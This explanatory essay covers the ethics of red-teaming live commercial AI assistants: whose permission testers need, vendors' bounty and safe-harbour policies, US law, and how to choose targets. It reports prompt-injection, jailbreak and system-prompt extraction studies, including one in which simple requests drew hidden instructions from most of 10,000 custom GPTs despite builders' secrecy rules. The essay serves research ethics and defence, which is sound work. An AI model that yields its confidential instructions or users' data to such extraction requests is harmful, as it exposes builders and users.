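# The ethics of red-teaming a live commercial AI product: choosing targets, protecting third parties and deleting extracted data

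## What is tested, what can leak and who can be hurt

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find and report its flaws. It began in military war-gaming, where one team played the enemy to expose weak points in its own side's plans, and later spread to computer security, as Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues recount in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). Companies, academics and hobbyists now red-team AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often on the same service that customers are using. Such a test can expose a stranger's conversation, the work of a small business that built on the service, or the trade secrets of the company that runs it. In response, norms have developed about whose permission a tester needs, what to attack, how much data to extract, when to delete it, what to publish and whom to tell first.

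### The layers of a live product

The bottom layer is the model, a program that produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called parameters. The vendor, the company that makes the model and runs the service, sets the parameters by training on a vast body of text. The vendor has the largest stake in this layer because it paid for that training. The people who wrote the training text, or who appear in it, have a smaller stake.

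The vendor's own product sits on top of the model. It consists of the assistant that the public opens in an app or browser, and the programming interface through which other companies' software sends text to the model. OpenAI, the vendor of ChatGPT, notes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement also shape what users get, along with the model itself. The vendor also adds text before each conversation to tell the assistant how to behave. Engineers call this text the system prompt, but "hidden instructions" is a plainer name because users do not normally see it. A fault in this product layer can affect everyone who uses the assistant.

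Other people then build on the service. A third-party configuration is an assistant that a business or a private person has set up with their own instructions, files or tools, such as the custom GPTs that ChatGPT's users can make. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls these builders "operators" in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It gives the example of an airline that forbids its customer-service assistant to discuss the weather, so that customers don't mistake a remark about rain for a forecast of delays. The instructions are the builder's work, and the builder may not know that anyone is testing them.

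The service also stores conversations. People tell assistants about their illnesses and debts, and paste in their employers' contracts and code, so a leak could harm both the users and the people or companies they wrote about. Lastly, an agent (an assistant that can take actions as well as write) can reach systems outside the service. For example, Anthropic's browser extension can navigate websites and fill in forms. The owner of a website that an agent visits, or a person it emails, may never have signed up for any AI product.

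### What a test can bring out

Extracted material is any information a test obtains that the system should not have revealed. Model parameters are the simplest kind, because the harm falls mainly on the vendor. A competitor who obtained them could run the model without paying to train it.

Hidden instructions are harder to classify. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) examined 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed, and found them closer to technical manuals, though commentators tend to read leaked prompts as revealing a company's values. About 58% of the classified words dealt with tools and protocols and about 5% with safety policy. These shares are approximate because the sorting method was rough (it was right on 35 of 48 passages in a check), but the gap is wide. The paper also compared leaked prompts for five Claude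 models with the versions Anthropic publishes. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, with most of the difference in material about tools. A vendor that keeps its prompt secret is therefore mainly protecting engineering details, some of which Anthropic chooses to publish in its *Release Notes*.

A builder may have more to lose, because the builder rents the model and writes its instructions (the system prompt), which can be most of what makes the product worth paying for. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) collected these hidden instructions from live chatbots on other people's websites. Asking the chatbot worked in 1% of cases, and the study relied on a security flaw it had found for the rest. *Just Ask* (2026) concludes that no vendor can keep a system prompt secret with current technology. If that is right, another tester reading a prompt adds little danger,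 but the builder may still care who reads it, and a thief could still use a password left in the text.

Models also memorise some of the text they learned from. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Their best runs on the first Harry Potter novel recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only long, nearly word-for-word passages. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. In the two American copyright suits that courts had decided by then, the judges remarked that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence of such copying, so an author may welcome a test that the vendor would rather nobody ran. But a private person whose address was memorised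 gains nothing from seeing it extracted.

Memorised text can even belong to the vendor. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, an outsider, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that it had memorised in training. Anthropic soon confirmed the document was real and published the full text in January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

Conversations and credentials (passwords, and the digital keys that let one program into another) affect users most directly. They are also the most likely to spread harm, because a working key opens another system whose owner had no part in the test. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) mentions an operation in which Microsoft's in-house red team extracted private user data.

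A third party is anyone a test can affect other than the tester and the vendor. Third parties include builders, users, people named in the data and owners of connected systems, and researchers keep identifying more. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents, lists the contacts whom one add-on secretly copied into emails, honest developers whom a false accusation might harm, and small organisations with no security team. It also lists the researchers themselves, who had to handle live malicious code.

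### Testing before release and testing in use

Much red-teaming happens at the vendor's request. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 of the company's AI products. Vendors also invite outsiders to test, sometimes before a product goes on sale. In either case, the vendor can supply a copy of the product with no customers in it, fill it with invented records, watch the logs and stop the test.

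An outsider who tests a live product has an ordinary account and none of those protections. She cannot see which database an answer came from or whether her queries are slowing the service for others. If a customer's record appears on her screen, she can find out whether it is real only by reading it, which violates the customer's privacy if it is. Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing other targets. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate mobile phones, ran every agent on the researchers' own equipment and used research prototypes instead of commercial products, partly to avoid harming live users.

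That caution limits what testers can learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks aimed at a model alone may not work against the finished product, and that testers who ignore the filters and databases around the model will miss flaws that criminals could use. OpenAI concedes that some edge cases show up only at scale. Earlier work had shown that Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download, had memorised whole books. But commercial services add safeguards, and nobody could tell from the downloadable model whether those safeguards worked, so Ahmed and colleagues had to run their book experiments on live products. They did so without trying to obtain any user's data, which suggests that the risk depends at least as much on what a tester tries to extract as on whether the product is live.

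The other attraction is independence, because an outsider can ask a question that the vendor would not have commissioned. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that the people with the power to define "risk" decide which harms get tested, and that the concerns of users from marginalised groups are often left out.

### Four principles, borrowed from medicine

Security researchers took their ethics largely from medical research. In 1974, after reports of abuses, the United States set up a national commission on experiments with human subjects. In the best-known American case, the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers had withheld effective treatment from poor black men to avoid interrupting the project. The commission's *Belmont Report* (1979) set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The federal regulations that followed, known as the Common Rule, put review boards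 in charge of applying these principles.

The Common Rule fit computing research poorly because it protects a "human subject", roughly a living person whom the researcher interacts with or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. Someone attacking a piece of software can easily conclude that no such person is involved. According to Bit by Bit's *Four principles*, ethical failures among computer security researchers led the US Department of Homeland Security to sponsor a new framework. David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally led the writing of that framework, *The Menlo Report* (2012), which kept the three Belmont principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It also changed the opening question from whether a study has human subjects to whether it could harm humans.

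Respect for persons means that people take part in research voluntarily and knowingly, and that researchers also consider people who are affected without being the target. If a tester makes a chatbot display a man's conversation about his debts, the tester has enrolled him in a study he did not volunteer for. *The Menlo Report* allows that the platform's owner may be able to consent on its customers' behalf when asking everyone is impractical.

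Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing probable benefits and minimizing probable harms. Ahmed and colleagues published complete comparisons of extracted text only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright. This let readers inspect the evidence without harming any rights-holder.

Justice concerns who carries the burden and who gets the benefit, and it rules out choosing people because they are convenient. Suppose a tester tries to prove a weakness in the vendor's platform by attacking a hundred hobbyists' chatbots, chosen because they are easy targets. The hobbyists then bear the risk of a test whose report is useful to the vendor.

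Under the principle of respect for law and public interest, researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply, be open about their methods and take responsibility for what they do. For an AI tester, that means reading the vendor's terms before the first query, looking for a safe harbour (a promise that testers who keep to stated conditions will not face lawsuits, prosecution or bans) and keeping a record that others can check. Where a law conflicts with the public interest, *The Menlo Report* allows for researchers not to follow it, provided they can justify their decision and accept the consequences.

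Researchers still work from this list. The ethics statement in *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a paper on sharing intelligence about cyber threats, goes through the four principles alongside the guidelines of USENIX Security, a leading conference in the field. But *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that the principles identify what matters in a case without settling which should take priority when they conflict, as they routinely do in security. For example, warning every builder about an unfixed flaw respects the builders, but it also makes it more likely that a criminal will hear of the flaw before the vendor has fixed it.

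### An invented test

Imagine a doctoral student who wants to know whether a popular assistant will reveal its hidden instructions. The vendor offers the assistant to the public and also hosts thousands of third-party configurations. One is a language tutor that a retired teacher built and sells by subscription. Another answers tenants' questions for a letting agency, and its instructions contain the password to the agency's booking calendar, though the student does not know this. She has a paid account and no invitation. Her decisions come roughly in this order:

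1. Does she need to extract anything? Patsakis and colleagues worked entirely from texts that were already public.
2. Whose permission does she need: the vendor's, the builders', or both? What will she do if the answer is no, or if she has no practical way of asking?
3. Which assistant does she attack? She could choose the vendor's own, the tutor, the letting agency's, or one that she builds herself for the purpose.
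4. How does she make sure that no tenant's message or pupil's essay turns up in the replies?
5. When does she stop? The first two sentences of the instructions might prove the flaw, while the full text would make a stronger paper.
6. What does she do with the text once she has it, above all if it includes a password? The vendor may want evidence, and every copy she keeps is one that somebody could steal.
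7. What goes into the paper? A single distinctive phrase from the tutor's instructions could lead readers to the teacher.
8. Who hears about the flaw first, and how long does she wait before telling everyone else?

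## Whose permission makes a test legitimate

People use the word "permission" for four different things: a vendor's express approval, a standing invitation, a safe harbour, and the absence of a rule against the test. Whether the doctoral student needs more than her paid account depends on which of these count as permission.

Express approval is a vendor's agreement to let a particular tester run a particular test. OpenAI, for example, gave it to researchers who wanted to extract part of a model's parameters. Express approval is the clearest permission a tester can have, but she has to ask for it, and the vendor can refuse or set conditions.

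A standing invitation is open to anyone who follows published rules. It is usually a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws. The company lists the products and the kinds of flaw that are "in scope". Testers should normally leave other products alone, but a kind of flaw may be out of scope only because the company doesn't pay for reports of it.

An invitation sets out what a tester may do, while a safe harbour limits the legal consequences she faces, including when she makes a small mistake. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, revised on 20 November 2026, contain a detailed safe harbour. Microsoft treats research that follows its bounty rules as "authorized" under US computer-crime and copyright law, and waives any site policies that would otherwise prohibit it. It also promises not to sue or alert the police over accidental or good-faith breaches.

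If no rule forbids a test but the vendor hasn't explicitly allowed it, the vendor has made the tester no promises and can still close her account.

### What vendors invite testers to do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all run bounties for ordinary security flaws, such as a fault that lets one customer into another's account, but they are more selective about flaws specific to AI.

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for this second group. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that somebody else's agent will read. The attack must work at least half the time and make the agent do something harmful or leak the user's information. The bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information. Hidden instructions might qualify, but the only example OpenAI gives is information about how its models reason.

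Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers between $100 and $30,000 for flaws in the consumer versions of its assistant. It typically pays nothing for attempts to leak the system prompt, for prompt injections that affect only the attacker, or for flaws in applications that users have built. In its general rules for testers, however, Microsoft encourages people to try to bypass the restrictions in a system prompt, provided they work within their own accounts. It forbids them to extract training data, model weights or configuration files without explicit permission. The student could therefore try to get round Copilot's hidden instructions, though Microsoft probably wouldn't pay her for it. She could not be sure whether the text of those instructions counts as configuration, which she would need explicit permission to extract.

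None of the four companies' open bounties normally pays for jailbreaks, which get a model to produce what its vendor's rules forbid. Brown and Jaycox (2024) gave Google's reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who performs it, so its harm to others is hard to assess. Google pays whoever reports a flaw first, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so no fix would be complete. None of these reasons implies that looking for jailbreaks is wrong, and Brown and Jaycox planned grants for researchers to study them.

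All four vendors still want to hear about such problems. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) directed concerns about content to the feedback button in Google's products, which records the model version and the context. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* confirmed that the new program still excluded jailbreaks. Microsoft's reporting site has an "AI derived harm" category, and Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 gives an email address for these reports.

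A company can accept reports of jailbreaks without permitting people to test for them. The February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* welcomed reports of jailbreaks but listed red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models among the exclusions. The May 2026 policy also puts jailbreaks out of scope, and its safe harbour protects research done in accordance with that policy. Someone who finds a jailbreak and emails it to Anthropic therefore cannot tell from the text whether the safe harbour covers her. Google gives such a person a slightly stronger basis for claiming permission, because its rules against misusing generative AI make an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes.

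For the most dangerous jailbreaks, vendors go back to giving testers express approval. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many different questions, if it yields detailed and harmful biological information. OpenAI (2026) runs a similar private programme that pays up to $50,000. Both vendors select applicants and make them sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of the protected model, but they may not publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem. Anthropic also has an open form for people who find such a jailbreak outside the programme.

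Secrecy is easy to defend when the finding could help somebody make a biological weapon, but it leaves the tester with the firmest permission the least free to tell the public that a safeguard failed. OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers involves a similar trade-off. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, says that OpenAI vets the members, commissions the work and decides who does it, and that some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

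### The case for a safe harbour

A researcher who wants to choose her own question needs a form of permission other than a commission. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere), then proposed that vendors promise to protect such researchers.

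They found that several developers had safe harbours for conventional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but that research into jailbreaks, or into whether a model would produce hate speech, generally broke the terms of service. They could find an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three of the seven (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney). They also knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but one case was public. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced other people's work, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

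Anyone can check the comparison of policies against the published documents. The evidence that fear keeps researchers away is weaker, because it comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who have an obvious interest in better protection. They admit that their sample left out people whom the legal uncertainty had deterred altogether, so it can't show how common that reaction is.

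Under the proposal's legal safe harbour, the vendor promises not to sue a good-faith researcher who follows its disclosure rules, and waives the terms that would forbid her work. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend her account, and to restore it after a mistaken suspension. She needs both, because a vendor that has only promised not to sue could still close the account that the rest of her research depends on, and one that has only promised to keep her account open could still sue her over how she used it.

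Protecting researchers from lawsuits is easier than protecting them from account suspensions, because a court can judge a researcher's conduct afterwards. A thief who copied customers' records would have broken the conditions of the vendor's promise not to sue and could not rely on it. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the promise would not help criminals, which seems right as far as lawsuits go. With suspensions, a vendor has to decide within hours or days whether an account that keeps asking for dangerous things belongs to a researcher or a criminal. The paper proposes that universities or non-profit bodies vouch for researchers in advance and answer for any misuse, or that the vendor suspend first and provide a transparent appeal. An appeal is slower for the researcher, but it does not require the vendor to leave a suspicious account open.

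A safe harbour also gives little protection if the company offering it can decide that a critic acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues said the most important condition was that this decision should not be "at the sole discretion" of the vendor, as it then was at Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's May 2026 policy still leaves the decision to Anthropic's "sole determination", though the company says it will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows its research guidelines. Microsoft also reserves the sole right to judge whether a breach was accidental or in good faith.

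### What vendors have adopted

The proposal had one early success when OpenAI, after reading a draft, extended its own safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the wording left some doubt about what it protected. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same team, was still arguing for it. The brief noted that many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

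Longpre and a wider group then wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which called for standard flaw reports and rules of engagement, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects.

In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other firms, published a standard promise that firms can make to researchers. A firm that adopts its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. In its guidance to clients, HackerOne also sides with researchers on who should judge good faith. It says the two parties should try to agree and, if they can't, look to established practice. It also says the company that made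 the promise should not decide alone or withdraw the protection afterwards.

The framework covers only AI systems that the adopting firm owns or controls, and adopting it does not add any product to the scope of the firm's bounty. HackerOne's announcement does not mention account suspensions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, argues that a safe harbour should cover suspensions as well as lawsuits, and that developers could promise this by contract without waiting for legislation.

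It is unclear whether the leading vendors will adopt the framework. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer but not as an adopter. Anthropic's older disclosure programme, now closed, used HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for conventional security research, but its current bounty uses Anthropic's own wording. Microsoft has also written its own terms. A tester who works on several vendors' products must therefore read several sets of terms, which a standard text was meant to avoid.

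### What American law adds

A vendor's promise binds only that vendor and cannot make an illegal test legal. For example, Longpre and colleagues note that deliberately prompting an image generator for certain content can be illegal in some places, whatever the purpose.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American statute on hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. It allows civil lawsuits as well as prosecutions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits, which is the question raised when someone uses an ordinary chatbot account in a way that the terms of service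 forbid.

In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing done solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to promote security or safety. It covers only federal charges, so a vendor can still sue. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told Johnson in January 2026 that the policy also "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A study of whether a chatbot gives racist advice, for example, does not obviously concern a "security flaw". HackerOne asked the department to clarify the point, but the department had given no further guidance by then.

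Copyright law adds a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. Researchers requested one for studying bias and other faults in generative AI. In October 2024 the Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office reasoned that the obstacles the researchers described came from the vendors' control of their own platforms, and that an exemption from section 1201 could not remove them. The refusal therefore did not establish that jailbreaking a chatbot breaks copyright law, but it left researchers dependent on the vendors' terms. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

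State legislators have concentrated on developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published in August 2026 by Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbours, reviewed bills from seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates an offence for researchers or a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an AI model as a tool. Using a model as a tool differs from attacking it, but a tester does both when she uses one assistant to help her probe another.

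Disclose.io expects the bills to affect such testers indirectly. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask whether the user has permission. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and notes that AI companies were refusing such requests before the bills were drafted. It prefers Connecticut's wording, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation and so excludes authorised tests. Under that wording, a developer can still treat an authorised test as misuse. Some European laws, by contrast, set out conditions for testers themselves.

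### When the terms of service forbid the test

Many people would say that a test is wrong if the terms of service forbid it, because the tester accepted those terms when she opened her account and people should keep their agreements.

She did accept the terms, but she had little choice. Nobody negotiates the terms of a chatbot account, and Longpre and colleagues point out that the prominent models, unlike search engines, require an account. Her agreement still matters, but less than it would if she had helped write the terms.

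It is often unclear whether a vendor's terms rule out a test. Microsoft waives conflicting site policies for research that follows its bounty rules, and Google's exception for scientific work may cover a test that its general ban on misuse seems to prohibit. A tester who reads only the general terms could abandon a study that the vendor would have allowed.

The argument for following a vendor's terms rests mostly on the duty to keep agreements, and the strength of that duty depends on what each term protects. A ban on reading other customers' data protects those customers, and a tester should leave their data alone even if the terms don't mention it. A ban on flooding the service with traffic protects everyone who uses it. Other terms mainly protect the vendor from embarrassment or expense. According to Longpre and colleagues, for example, Meta's licence for its Llama 2 model ended a user's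 access if she used the model's output in an intellectual property lawsuit.

Critics reply that requiring testers to obey terms of that last sort would let vendors decide who may criticise them. If breaking any term made a test wrong, a vendor could rule out an awkward question by adding a clause. Vendors sometimes treat unwelcome evidence as an attack. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had obtained its examples by hacking ChatGPT.

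The reply is weaker when a researcher has another way to investigate. She can download some models and attack them on her own computer, where she has no account to lose, or she can work from prompts that others have already published, as Patsakis and colleagues did. The reply is strongest when she can answer her question only by testing the live product, as in the book experiments by Ahmed and colleagues. Vendors also have a respectable reason to write broad bans, because they often cannot tell a researcher from a criminal by what each types.

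A ban in the terms of service is a reason not to run a test, and its strength depends on what the ban protects. Breaking a term that protects other people is very hard to excuse, but a serious public interest can outweigh a term that protects only the vendor's reputation. A tester who breaks such a term may well lose her account and should be ready to defend her decision openly.

### When the vendor has approved the test

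A tester with the vendor's approval may think she needs no one else's, since the vendor owns the system and can therefore let people test it.

A vendor can authorize tests of the model and its own assistant, but many products now connect to systems that belong to others. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers agents that use MCP, a standard way of connecting an assistant to outside tools and data, but OpenAI requires anyone who tests those connections to obey the outside companies' terms as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes any system that a third party runs, even one with an Anthropic web address. Microsoft states that it "cannot and do[es] not authorize security research in the name of other entities".

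Microsoft (2025) announced in December that a critical flaw with a direct effect on its online services would qualify for a bounty regardless of who owned the faulty code, because attackers don't care who owns it either. This makes sense as a way to protect customers, but a tester could earn a reward from Microsoft for finding a flaw in another company's service and then have to face that company's lawyers alone. To reduce this risk, Microsoft will not give the other company the tester's name without her written permission, and it will not pass on even an anonymous version of her report until the company has promised in writing not to take legal action. These measures protect the tester after the test, but they don't mean that the other company consented to it.

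Users' conversations are stored on computers that the vendor controls. The vendor can authorise a tester to use those computers, but it has no right to offer her its customers' secrets, just as hiring a locksmith to test a hotel's bedroom doors doesn't entitle him to read the guests' letters.

*The Menlo Report* lets a platform's owner consent on its customers' behalf. This is reasonable for small, reversible effects that customers would expect, such as a few slow replies during a test. It is much less convincing when a stranger may read about someone's illness, and it does not work at all for the people users write about, since many of them have no relationship with the vendor. In their bounty rules, Anthropic and Microsoft tell testers to keep away from customers' data and do not try to consent on customers' behalf.

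A vendor may be able to authorise access to the service that a custom assistant runs on, but the assistant's instructions and files are its builder's work. When Microsoft held a bounty event for its workplace Copilot in February and March 2026, it excluded flaws in insecurely designed agents that users had built. Testers would earn nothing for finding such flaws, but the builders had no say in whether anyone looked for them. A vendor could obtain informed consent by asking builders, when they publish an assistant, whether they accept security tests. Testers could then avoid the assistants of builders who declined.

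A builder's consent covers only what belongs to the builder. If the letting agency in the invented example agreed to the student's test, she could ethically read the agency's instructions. But the tenants whose messages might appear in the replies would not have consented, and the vendor could still close her account.

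## Choosing the target: the vendor's own product or what others built on it

A tester can avoid many of these consent problems by choosing her target well. The doctoral student wants to know whether a popular assistant will reveal its hidden instructions, and she could test at least five kinds of target to find out. The table lists them roughly in order of how many people a successful attack would expose.

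| Target | Whom a successful attack exposes | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public model on the tester's own computer | People whose details appear in the training text | How that kind of model behaves | Whether a commercial service's safeguards would stop the attack |
| A copy of the product, or a pair of accounts, that the tester controls | Almost nobody, if she uses invented data | That a flaw exists, and how it works | How many other people have the same flaw |
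| An assistant that the tester built on the live service | The vendor | Whether the service protects a builder's instructions | How well real builders protect theirs |
| The vendor's own product | The vendor, and its users if the flaw reaches their data | Whether the vendor's own safeguards work | Whether other people's assistants are weaker or stronger |
| A stranger's assistant | The builder, the builder's users and the owners of connected systems | Whether that assistant is vulnerable and, over many assistants, how common the flaw is | Whether the vendor or the builder is at fault |

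Which target is less risky to test depends on what the tester tries to extract. Requesting the hidden instructions of the vendor's own product exposes only the vendor's text. Trying to reach stored conversations in that product could expose more people than attacking almost any third-party chatbot, because the vendor has far more users.

An assistant that the student builds herself is a strong choice for her question. She can write its instructions, include a made-up phrase, and use a second account to try to extract them, without exposing any other builder. Unlike researchers who attack strangers' assistants, she has the original text, so she can tell whether the output matches it or is a plausible fabrication.

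### Starting with a public model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, made an early case for choosing a low-harm target. They wanted to know whether a language model would reproduce passages that it had seen in only a few documents. They attacked GPT-2, which anyone could download, rather than GPT-3, a newer and larger model that OpenAI already sold access to. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on public web pages, so any passage the attack recovered was already on the open web.

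The researchers also had a scientific reason. OpenAI had never released the exact collection of pages, so they could not tune their attack to its contents, even by accident. They generated 600,000 samples of text, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised, and searched the web for matches. OpenAI then checked the samples against the real training data, and in total 604 were memorised.

Even this target exposed some third parties. Of the memorised passages, 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 16 contained private individuals' contact details. One included a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. That person had published the details as the contact for a software project, but Carlini and colleagues argued that repeating them in another setting could still infringe privacy. They asked the person's permission before using the example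 and masked the details in print.

The choice of GPT-2 left a large gap in the evidence about commercial products. GPT-2 is a bare model, without the filters and hidden instructions of a modern assistant. Its training text also contained nothing confidential, so Carlini and colleagues called their attacks "not particularly severe". They expected stronger results from an attack on a model trained on sensitive data, but they had not run one. They noticed a memorised passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published, which suggested that the problem was not limited to GPT-2. A vendor could still have argued that its safeguards would stop a deliberate attack, a claim that Ahmed and colleagues later tested in their book experiments.

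Researchers did not need to attack a live service to show that models memorise rare text, and the question that remained by the time someone attacked one was much narrower. That is a good reason to start with the least harmful target that could answer at least part of the question.

### Ten thousand strangers' assistants

In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), Wei, Xue and their colleagues chose the target that exposes the most people. They sorted a list of 100,000 custom GPTs by number of conversations and drew a random sample of 10,000. Between July and October 2024, their software opened each GPT's page and tried to obtain its hidden instructions.

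Simple requests worked on 95.1% of the assistants. Disguised requests, some of which the researchers adapted by hand, raised the total to 98.8%. For about half of the rest, the researchers pieced together an approximation over several rounds of conversation. The figures are for OpenAI's service in 2024, and the company has replaced its models several times since.

Some of the results were useful to builders. Of the 10,000 assistants, 2,157 were explicitly told to keep their instructions secret, and 77.5% of those still revealed them in response to a simple request. Instructions were better protected if they listed examples of suspicious requests and supplied a fixed refusal. Other results were useful to users. The researchers examined 1,568 assistants that offered outside services and found that 738 collected what users typed. Eight collected personal details they did not need, usually an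 email address.

In their ethics section, Wei and Xue promise to use the extracted instructions only for research and never to publish the working copies they made of other people's assistants. They say they will report their methods and the risky assistants to OpenAI. They also promise to release only part of their attack prompts, and only to applicants who will use them for research, although the paper prints ten of them.

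The ethics section does not mention asking builders for consent, telling them afterwards, or deleting their instructions. A builder can't tell from the paper whether her instructions were collected or when, if ever, they will be deleted.

The reference list includes twelve builders' assistants, with names and web addresses, and several of the builders appear under what look like personal names. Eight of the assistants are there because they collected unnecessary data, and users have a real interest in knowing which ones. The other four are two pairs with identical instructions, which Wei and Xue treat as a sign of possible copyright infringement. Readers can't tell from identical text who copied whom, or whether both builders used the same template. If one did copy the other, the paper has listed the builder who was copied along with the one who copied, and hasn't distinguished between them.

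*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* had already found the main weakness in a much smaller study, published in November 2023, the month OpenAI launched custom GPTs. The vast majority of the GPTs tested would disclose both their hidden instructions and the files their builders had uploaded. The study had about one-fiftieth as many targets as the larger one, but taking files can intrude further on each builder because the files may contain other people's work. It warned that a thief could use such material to copy an assistant and claim to own it.

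### The argument for attacking the vendor's own product

The case for leaving builders alone rests on five premises:

- The vendor can fix the flaw.
- The vendor has invited the test, or can approve it.
- The vendor can bear the exposure.
- The builder has agreed to nothing.
- The builder may lose work that provides a living.

If all five are true, a tester who could answer her question on the vendor's own product should not attack a builder's.

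Who can fix a flaw depends on who made the mistake. When the same simple requests succeed against 95% of assistants from unconnected builders, the likely cause is the service they share. Wei and Xue suggest filtering requests before they reach the model, and OpenAI is better placed to do that than a retired teacher who has built a language tutor, though it may not be able to solve the problem completely if *Just Ask* is right. But only the letting agency can remove the calendar password from its own instructions, and a test of the vendor's product would never find that password.

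The premise about invitations is mostly true, because a large vendor has a published policy and people who answer requests. But a tester can also write to builders, many of whom put their name or website on their assistant's page. Writing to 10,000 builders would be a project in itself, but writing to 200 takes a few days, so a tester with that few to contact can't cite difficulty as a reason for not asking.

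A company of OpenAI's size can survive the exposure of some hidden instructions, which are mostly technical detail. It is harder to say that it can bear the exposure of its customers' conversations, because the customers would suffer most of that harm. The premise that the vendor can bear the harm therefore supports attacking the vendor's secrets, but not an attack that might reach users. The premise is also weaker for a small vendor, which may depend on a few trade secrets as heavily as any builder does.

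Of the builders, 2,157 had written an explicit refusal. They addressed it to the assistant and not to researchers, but it leaves little doubt about what they wanted. A defender of the surveys could still say that they accepted the risk by publishing their assistants on a public store, where anyone may type anything. When 324 assistants withstood all the automated attempts, Wei and Xue composed new requests by hand and obtained the instructions of 217 more. This makes sense as science, since nobody can learn which defences work by testing only undefended assistants. But it also means that the researchers put their greatest effort into overriding the builders who had objected most carefully.

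The premise about livelihoods needs the most qualification. A builder loses business if a competitor gets the instructions, but a researcher who reads them and keeps them private does not cause that loss. Wei and Xue also found that a considerable number of assistants had instructions only a few characters long, so many builders had little to lose.

For the others, the danger is a leak from the researchers' own collection. Wei and Xue checked that their extracted text was genuine by making copies of 50 assistants and putting the same questions to each copy and its original. The average similarity in meaning between a copy's answer and the original's was 0.814, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.825 between two answers from the same original. The copies were therefore almost as good as the originals, and anyone who stole the collection could have made thousands more. Each builder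 faced a small chance of a serious loss without having a say in it.

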